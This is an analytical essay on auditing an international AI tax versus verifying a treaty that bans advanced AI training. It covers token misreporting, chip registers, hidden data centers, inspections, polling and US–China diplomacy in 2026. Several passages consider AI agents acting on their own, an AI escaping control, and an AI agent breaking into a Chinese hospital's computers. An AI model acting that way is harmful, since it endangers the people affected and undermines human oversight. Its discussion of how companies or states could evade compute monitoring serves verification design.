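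Outsiders struggle to count tokens partly because they can't see all of them. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and developers usually bill for the notes but show customers only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a single request to an OpenAI model that used 2,624 hidden tokens.

Statistical checks might make up for this. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe a test in which an independent auditor sends a model one request after another. They show that the test always detects misreporting eventually and rarely accuses an honest company. But *Token Inflation* (2026) finds that dishonest companies could fool three recent auditing methods, and concludes that stronger guarantees need independent evidence of the computation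 performed.

These studies are about companies that charge customers for too many tokens, while a tax office would look for companies that report too few. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, overcharging customers also raises the tax. At a 10% rate, a company that bills $120 for $100 worth of tokens owes $12 instead of $10. To evade the tax, it would have to hide some of what customers paid, which customers' own accounts could expose. A percentage tax could therefore rely mostly on ordinary tax audits, while a fixed charge per token would need the technical audits.

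The standard charge would also be unfair to some honest companies. Suppose a typical model uses 2,000 tokens per request, and a company with a more concise model correctly reports 500. If officials can't confirm that figure, they tax the company on 2,000, four times what it should owe. Irwin and colleagues want an independent commission to keep the averages up to date, which would be a lot of work in a field that changes this fast.

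Some companies, such as Google, both develop models and own the data centers that run them. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to these companies, which would then be checking themselves. An international tax would be harder still to check, because tokens used in Argentina may come from a data center in Texas. Argentina could check its own residents' payments, but it would need American help to check the token counts.

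#### Companies that run their own models

A company can also download a model and run it on its own chips. It then buys no tokens, and no cloud company records what it does. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their audits. They suggest research into hardware that can report how its owner uses it, and an international register of advanced chips, an idea they take from Sastry and colleagues.

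A register alone would show that a bank owns 64 H100s, but not whether the bank uses them to answer customers' questions or to calculate loan risk. Officials could charge every owner a fixed amount per chip, but that would turn the token tax into a chip tax.

A low tax rate would limit evasion. A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens would save $100,000 by escaping a 10% tax, which is a weak reason to buy $500,000 worth of chips and hire people to run them. A 100% tax would give the company a much stronger reason.

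Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on compute may be easier to audit than one on tokens. Officials could count a data center's chips and estimate how heavily they are used. If they assumed that the chips ran at 50% of their maximum speed when the true figure was 55%, they would collect about 9% too little tax, which a finance ministry could easily tolerate.

### What inspectors would need to know under a ban

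*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking compliance with an AI treaty into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers describe their work accurately, that this work is legal, that known data centers are not used for undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centers but find only 40% of hidden data centers, the chance of catching a determined cheat is about 40%.

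In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for enforcing AI treaties. They found that the proposals focus more on chips already under supervision than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as more efficient training reduces the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

#### Registering chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to register the location, type and number of their chips, with serial numbers where possible. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Governments could compare the register with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies.

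Public information already shows who owns most of the world's advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips without a known owner.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers accounts for just 15% of the chips, but it covers only the largest sites and uses only public sources.

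#### Finding data centers

The largest data centers are easy to find because they use so much power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large sites within days or weeks. Since a few large sites hold most of the world's chips, most chips would come under supervision early.

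Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most sites with the power of at least 10,000 H100s if nobody were trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to find. Governments couldn't completely rule out that another government was deliberately hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although sites near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

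Whether this is good enough depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The table shows how long a site running its chips at half their maximum speed would take to reach three limits that Koopmanschap and Barten found in existing proposals.

| Limit on a training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 12 days | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
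| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 117 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (two other proposals) | 32 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |

A training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to check today, because a site small enough to escape notice would need years to reach it. A limit of 10²⁴ would require governments to find sites that current methods would probably miss. But the higher limit would allow far more capable models, and governments would have to lower it as training became more efficient.

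In the most optimistic research, Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident that others were complying with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. That conclusion does not necessarily extend to the much lower limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 16 times that limit.

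#### Controlling chip production

New chips are easier to control than old ones. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors would follow each chip from the plant to a registered data center. A plant whose output they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that this would work today and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. They also expect tracking to keep working well if the treaty's limits are lowered, because inspectors follow every chip individually. But they study only whether the controls are technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other. China would have to let foreign inspectors into the factories that supply Huawei, which may be harder to achieve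 than any of the technical controls.

#### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell legal work from forbidden training. Training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slower cables, which would make large training runs impractical but still let people use existing models. Inspectors could also measure power use and repeat samples of the declared work to see whether they get the same results. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

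Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but need much more work | Owners might have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Need development, but could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
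| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated samples of work | Need development, but could fit existing chips | May miss small violations |
| Whistleblowers | Could start soon | Depends on how many insiders know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Already exists | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

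Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring inside chips would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready within months. They think adding it to existing chips would take another one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on human inspectors for its first several years.

Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million advanced chips would cost about $600 billion. Devices outside the chips would avoid much of this cost, but nobody has yet shown that they would work against a government determined to cheat.

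Better technology could also protect secrets, which matters because governments may reject inspections that reveal too much. Some chips can already run a test on a confidential model and reveal only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues warn that current versions are probably not secure enough for a treaty between rivals.

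Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at military and intelligence data centers than at other sites. This might make a treaty acceptable to the military, but a rival would trust these sites least.

Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether an existing model was helping with forbidden research. This is a gap in the draft treaty, and better models have probably widened it.

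*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking limits on research itself by looking for new methods in the training done on monitored chips. This couldn't reveal work in secret data centers, but it would keep new methods out of the largest known ones.

#### Inspections and whistleblowers

The draft treaty would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If a country had 1,000 possible sites, 20 random visits would cover only 2% of them, so inspectors would need good information about where to look.

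Whistleblowers could provide some of the evidence needed to check compliance. Scher and colleagues propose offering them and their families asylum, and canceling any contract that requires them to keep a violation secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including whistleblowers, spies and interviews, as highly feasible and ready in less than a year.

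Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a project when more people know about it. If each of 200 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. These figures may be too high, because a government would choose people it trusted and could threaten them.

### How much can go unnoticed

Suppose AI companies sell $100 billion of services to customers in countries with a common 10% tax, and 5% of the sales escape it. Governments collect $9.5 billion instead of $10 billion. They could raise the rate to about 10.5% to make up the difference, or find the missing sales later and collect the tax with interest.

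The same 5% of the world's chips, the million or so without a known owner, could ruin a ban. They would do little harm to the treaty if thousands of small companies used them to run chatbots. But if they were all as fast as H100s, a single project could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days with only 1% of them, or 10,000 chips. Fining the project afterward wouldn't undo the training.

Even a high chance of catching each secret project may be too low if several governments or companies attempt one. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching each project and there are 20 attempts, the chance that at least one goes undetected is 64%. To reduce that to 5%, inspectors would need about a 99.7% chance of catching each one.

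This makes a ban look more fragile than it might be. A good chance of detection would discourage most attempts, so there might be two instead of 20. Inspectors would also have several chances to find a long project. A 20% chance of finding it each month would give them a 93% chance of finding it within a year.

A single violation might also be harmless, because developers had already trained dozens of models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A strict limit leaves a safety margin between the smallest violation and superintelligence. If superintelligence needed 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to train it. The ban could then work despite some cheating for as long as the margin lasted, but nobody knows how large the margin is.

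### A tax that has to prevent a catastrophe

An AI tax can work despite some errors only if its purpose is to raise money. If it is meant to stop a dangerous project, officials need to find that project, because that project would do the same damage even if the other 95% of developers paid.

A high tax also gives developers more reason to hide training runs. Under a 10% tax, a developer would save $100 million by hiding the training run that costs $1 billion and earns $3 billion. If a developer who got caught had to pay the tax plus a $500 million fine, declaring the run would be cheaper on average as long as the chance of getting caught was above one in six.

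Under the $2 billion tax needed to remove all the profit, a developer who hides a training run keeps $2 billion if nobody notices and loses $500 million if caught. Hiding the run is therefore worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught is above 80%. A tax that does more to discourage dangerous training needs better monitoring.

Fines may do nothing to deter a government that wants a military advantage. A tax on a state project might only move money from one ministry to another, so other countries would still need a way to make the government stop.

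### Could a tax prepare the way for a ban?

A common tax could create some of the records that a later ban would need. Irwin and colleagues' tax would use cloud companies' records and an international chip register, but they propose these only for taxation. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips and working with cloud companies before there is a treaty.

How much a tax would help depends on what it covers.

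| Information | Percentage tax on AI sales | Compute tax | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and customers' locations | Essential | Not needed | Not needed |
| Who owns which chips | Useful for companies that run their own models | Essential | Essential |
| How much work the chips do | Useful as a cross-check | Essential | Essential |
| What kind of work they do | Rarely needed | Needed if some work is exempt | Essential |
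| Where hidden chips are | Rarely needed | Useful | Essential |

A compute tax would therefore do much more than a tax on sales to prepare for a ban. It would give countries that don't fear superintelligence a reason to build a chip register. The register could also make it quicker to add secure monitoring to old chips, since governments would already know where the chips were.

The register would soon cover most of the world's computing power. If total capacity doubled every nine months, roughly its recent pace, today's chips would make up one sixteenth of it after three years, and a million untracked chips would fall from 5% of the total to about 0.3%.

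Tracking only new chips would be more useful for a tax than for a ban, because a single project with enough old chips could defeat a ban. For this reason, Scher and colleagues argue that tracking new chips alone isn't enough. The old chips will eventually wear out, but that takes several years.

Tax records would have other gaps. Tax offices usually keep companies' records confidential, and China would be unlikely to accept the American tax office's word that there were no secret projects. A tax also gives chip owners a reason not to register. Scher and colleagues would instead reward registration, for example by buying chips or subsidizing electricity.

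Governments might also come to depend on the tax revenue. A ban would end most of the revenue from taxing large training runs, so finance ministries might oppose it. A tax on AI use would be less of an obstacle to a ban, because the draft treaty would let people keep using existing models.

Governments that already want a ban could start a chip register directly, without first introducing a tax. A tax would be useful mainly for bringing in governments that aren't yet worried, and only if they agreed to share their records. A tax on a percentage of sales would be the easiest to audit but would do the least to prepare for a ban.

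## Public support, approval rules and AI diplomacy since 2025

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but far fewer want them to stop. A president who agreed to a ban might also need 67 votes in the Senate, while an AI tax could pass with 51.

### What Americans want

In late September 2026 the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Given the margin of error, the true share who think it is too fast is probably between 61% and 67%. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February.

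People who think AI is moving too fast may disagree about what to do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) gave Americans four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Of those polled, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. So 77% wanted companies to at least slow down, but only 30% chose anything like a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

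The Quinnipiac question was about American companies and didn't mention inspectors or a promise from China, so the 30% weren't endorsing a treaty. Some people might be more willing to stop if China stopped too, while others might distrust any deal with China.

An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found much more support for stopping. Just under two thirds of Americans backed a pause until advanced AI is proven safe, and nearly three quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap with Quinnipiac's 30%. Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown instead of a stop, and nearly half did.

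*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that wording changes the numbers but not the overall result. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

Safety rules have more public support than a halt to AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. These results suggest that the public would be more likely to support the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, under which developers stop only if tests show danger, than an outright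 ban.

### How much voters care

Public concern puts little pressure on governments if people vote on other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and did name AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely.

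| What people said | Share of those polled | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should meet safety standards even if AI slows down | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | AP-NORC |
| Companies should stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% | Jain |
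| AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% | Jain |

Jain's figures are from before the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded the Quinnipiac poll, so AI may matter more to voters now.

Voters also worry about different dangers. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY*, a CNN poll in September 2026 found that nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. Supporters of a ban mainly fear AI acting on its own, while people more worried about human misuse might prefer rules on how AI is used.

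#### A growing gap between the parties

A treaty that needs two thirds of the Senate would almost certainly need votes from both parties. In late May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap between the parties had grown from 5 points to 22.

Differences between the two polls could explain part of that change. But President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), and some Republicans may have followed him. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) found a similar split on another question in September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of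 AI very serious. A majority of Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, so a Republican senator could support a slowdown without defying most of the party's voters.

The argument about competing with China seems to persuade fewer people than politicians might expect. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said that competing with China should be a very important goal of AI policy, while about eight in ten said so about keeping AI under human control. An earlier poll, run in June 2024 by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, asked about something closer to a worldwide limit. According to TIME, half of American voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and strict testing. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to beat China. The question described American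 enforcement, not a treaty that would also bind the United States.

### Whether voters would prefer a tax

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting American workers a high priority. An AI tax could pay for that, but so could other taxes, and voters might prefer limits on layoffs.

Experience with climate policy suggests that voters can dislike a tax even when they want what it would achieve. Washington State has held three votes on charging for carbon dioxide. In 2016, 59% voted against a carbon tax, although it came with cuts to other taxes. In 2018, about 57% voted against a carbon fee that would have paid for clean energy. The legislature then passed an emissions cap that falls over time and requires companies to buy permits. When opponents tried to repeal the cap in 2024, 62% voted to keep it.

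The voters may have been choosing whatever was already in place, rather than preferring a cap to a tax. "No" won all three times, and in 2024 a "no" vote kept the cap. By then, permit sales were also funding projects that people could see.

A token tax would have the same problem as the carbon tax, because customers could see it on their bills. The draft ban might annoy ordinary users less at first, since they could keep using today's models and wouldn't know what the banned ones could have done. AI companies would probably prefer the tax.

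### Opinion outside the United States

People in most other countries seem less worried. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

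Voters who like AI might still support taxing foreign AI companies, but they would put less pressure on their governments to ban advanced AI. This weaker pressure would matter most if a ban lasted long enough for their countries to become able to build advanced AI.

### Four routes through Washington

The United States Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s.

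Congress can pass taxes more easily than most other laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because a minority can otherwise prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster. Faivre and Cen point out that tax bills can avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. They see this as a significant advantage of taxing AI over regulating it.

| Route | Senate votes needed if all 100 vote | What it could do |
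|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | Ban advanced AI, or change which country may tax AI profits |
| Ordinary law | 60 to end debate | Ban advanced AI, tax it, or approve an international agreement |
| Budget reconciliation | 51, or 50 and the vice president | Tax AI |
| Executive agreement | none | Make promises the president already has the power to keep |

Ordinary laws and reconciliation also need a majority in the House of Representatives and the president's signature.

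The tax's advantage over a ban depends on its design. If every member passed the same tax as domestic law, as governments did with the global minimum tax, Congress could approve it by simple majority through reconciliation. If the agreement overrode existing tax treaties, as Pillar One would have done, it would probably need 67 Senate votes, as a ban would. A simple majority could also repeal the tax, so other governments might not rely on an American promise to keep it.

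Reconciliation would be a poor way to pass a ban written as a tax. Senators can object to any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its real purpose. A 10% tax on AI sales would raise money and should pass that test. A tax so high that nobody trained a large model would raise almost nothing, so opponents could argue that it was really a regulation.

A two-thirds majority is hard to win, but the Senate has reached it for several arms control treaties. It approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but a treaty banning all nuclear tests got only 48 votes in 1999. The treaties that passed had the president's support and usually the military's. A ban on advanced AI would need both, and would face an industry with far more money than the makers of landmines or nerve gas.

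#### What a president could do alone

A president can quickly make an executive agreement with another government without Senate approval, but a later president can drop the agreement just as quickly. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change this way in 2016. Donald Trump took the United States out, Joe Biden brought it back in, and Trump took it out again.

An executive agreement could easily cover the early steps that Scher and colleagues propose, such as warning China before a large training run by a government laboratory. A promise to stop private companies from training models would be harder to keep, because the president would need a law that allowed it. Only Congress can impose a new tax. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States can commit to significant limits on its armaments. It is unclear whether an AI model counts as an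 armament under that law.

Congress could approve an AI ban as an ordinary law, which would need 60 votes in the Senate instead of the 67 needed for a treaty. In 1972 President Nixon sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate, but he asked both houses of Congress to approve a five-year limit on missile launchers as an ordinary law.

### Approval in Europe and China

In the European Union, a ban could be easier to approve than a tax. EU tax laws generally need all 27 governments to agree, and a tax that goes directly into the EU budget also needs approval in every member state. The EU passed its AI Act under a rule that requires only 15 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If each government had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, all 27 would agree only about a quarter of the time, while at least 15 would almost always agree. Real governments influence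 one another, so these odds are only an illustration.

Ireland could block an EU tax on AI but not an EU law against training very large models. That law wouldn't cover national security, which remains the responsibility of each member state, or the American and Chinese laboratories that matter most to a ban.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and Chinese law requires legislation for new taxes. The Communist Party's leaders actually decide, so if Xi Jinping wanted either agreement, approval would be very likely. The committee has resisted at least once, in 1999, when a plan to replace road fees with a fuel tax fell one vote short of approval. It passed the plan six months later.

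This makes China's approval easier to get, but it also lets one leader abandon the commitment. Chinese negotiators, in turn, could worry that a US president may sign a treaty that the Senate then rejects.

### A dialogue and a hotline

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. The White House then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the name the Trump administration now uses for all AI. It said the next exchange would take place by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

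Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. For example, the agreement doesn't settle whether Washington would have to notify Beijing if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers.

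Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Such a system could be very useful if an AI escaped control or one side mistook an accident for an attack, but it would not prevent either country from building the AI.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. A ban with international inspectors would almost certainly be a form of global governance, so the Trump administration would have to change its position to accept one.

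Xi sounded more open to limits on AI than Trump. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI should always remain "under human control". Trump had said earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". Xi's statement is weak evidence that China would accept a ban, because almost any government could agree with it, and China, as the country that is behind, has a good reason to want the leading country to slow down.

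Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together". Other analysts thought modest steps could lead to closer cooperation as more people use AI.

### The understanding on military AI

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and called it one of the trip's major achievements.

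Bessent described the promise in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI shouldn't act on its own in "major military actions". A drone would need a person's approval to choose a target under the first version, but under the second it could choose one itself as long as a person had ordered the attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

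The promise would also be almost impossible to check, because a missile launched by an officer looks the same from outside as one launched by a computer. Both sides probably give up little by making it, since generals have their own reasons to keep control of major operations. Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Under the four tests of feasibility, the understanding scores well on agreement and participation but low on depth, and nobody can measure compliance.

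The understanding limits only how the two countries use AI. Both could comply and still race to build superintelligence, which a ban would prohibit.

The United States and China were still competing over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. He said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought it was "probably many years behind".

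Export controls can slow Chinese AI development now, but they may make a later ban harder to negotiate. If they push China to make more of its own chips, access to foreign chips would be a weaker reward for joining the ban, and inspectors would have more factories to monitor.

### Companies and the United Nations

Some AI companies have shown restraint without a law or treaty requiring it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which suggests that a slowdown by American companies may not last unless Chinese ones slow down too.

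The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, also applies only to companies. Reuters reported in December that six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors who learn to examine these companies could later help inspectors enforce a treaty. The accord includes no Chinese companies so far, and its members can leave.

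The United Nations involves more countries but has less power over the laboratories. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue about governing it. The panel and the dialogue can inform governments and bring them together, but they can't forbid anything. On September 23, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks.

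The Security Council could do much more if its five permanent members agreed, because its resolutions can bind every country. In 2004 it required all of them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. If the United States and China agreed on a ban, the council could extend it to countries that hadn't signed, as long as Britain, France and Russia didn't veto the resolution. But either the United States or China could veto a ban it didn't want, so the council can't replace an agreement between them.

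### AI and the tax talks

The United States doesn't want the OECD's talks on taxing the digital economy to cover AI. In June 2026, Rebecca Burch, a US Treasury official and the top American delegate to the OECD, called AI "the straw that broke the camel's back". She understood why others wanted to include it, but thought the negotiators would never finish defining the problem, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says* (2026).

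Her argument has some merit, because governments failed to put Pillar One into effect even without having to define AI. But it also suits the country whose companies would pay most of the tax. The difficulty of defining AI is a better reason to discuss AI separately than not to discuss it. Broader rules for digital services would also remove the need to define it.

American politicians have proposed taxes of their own. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of shares to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centers' energy use. These plans would keep the money in the United States. If Congress passed one of them,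 the United States would find it harder to argue that AI companies can't be defined well enough to tax, but it might object even more strongly to France also taxing the same companies.

### What Washington will discuss

American officials don't want the OECD to take up AI taxation. They are willing to talk to China about the danger from AI, but they reject international control. Discussions between the two governments are therefore further along on restraint than on a common tax. This is a poor guide to which agreement will come first, because other countries can tax AI use without Washington's consent, though they risk tariffs, while a global ban on advanced AI would require it.

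The dialogue was only about ten weeks old in early December 2026, while governments took eight years to reach the 2021 tax deal. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Another general statement about human control would change little. An agreement to warn each other before large training runs would be better evidence that the two countries might one day accept a limit, because each would have to reveal something about the AI it is building.
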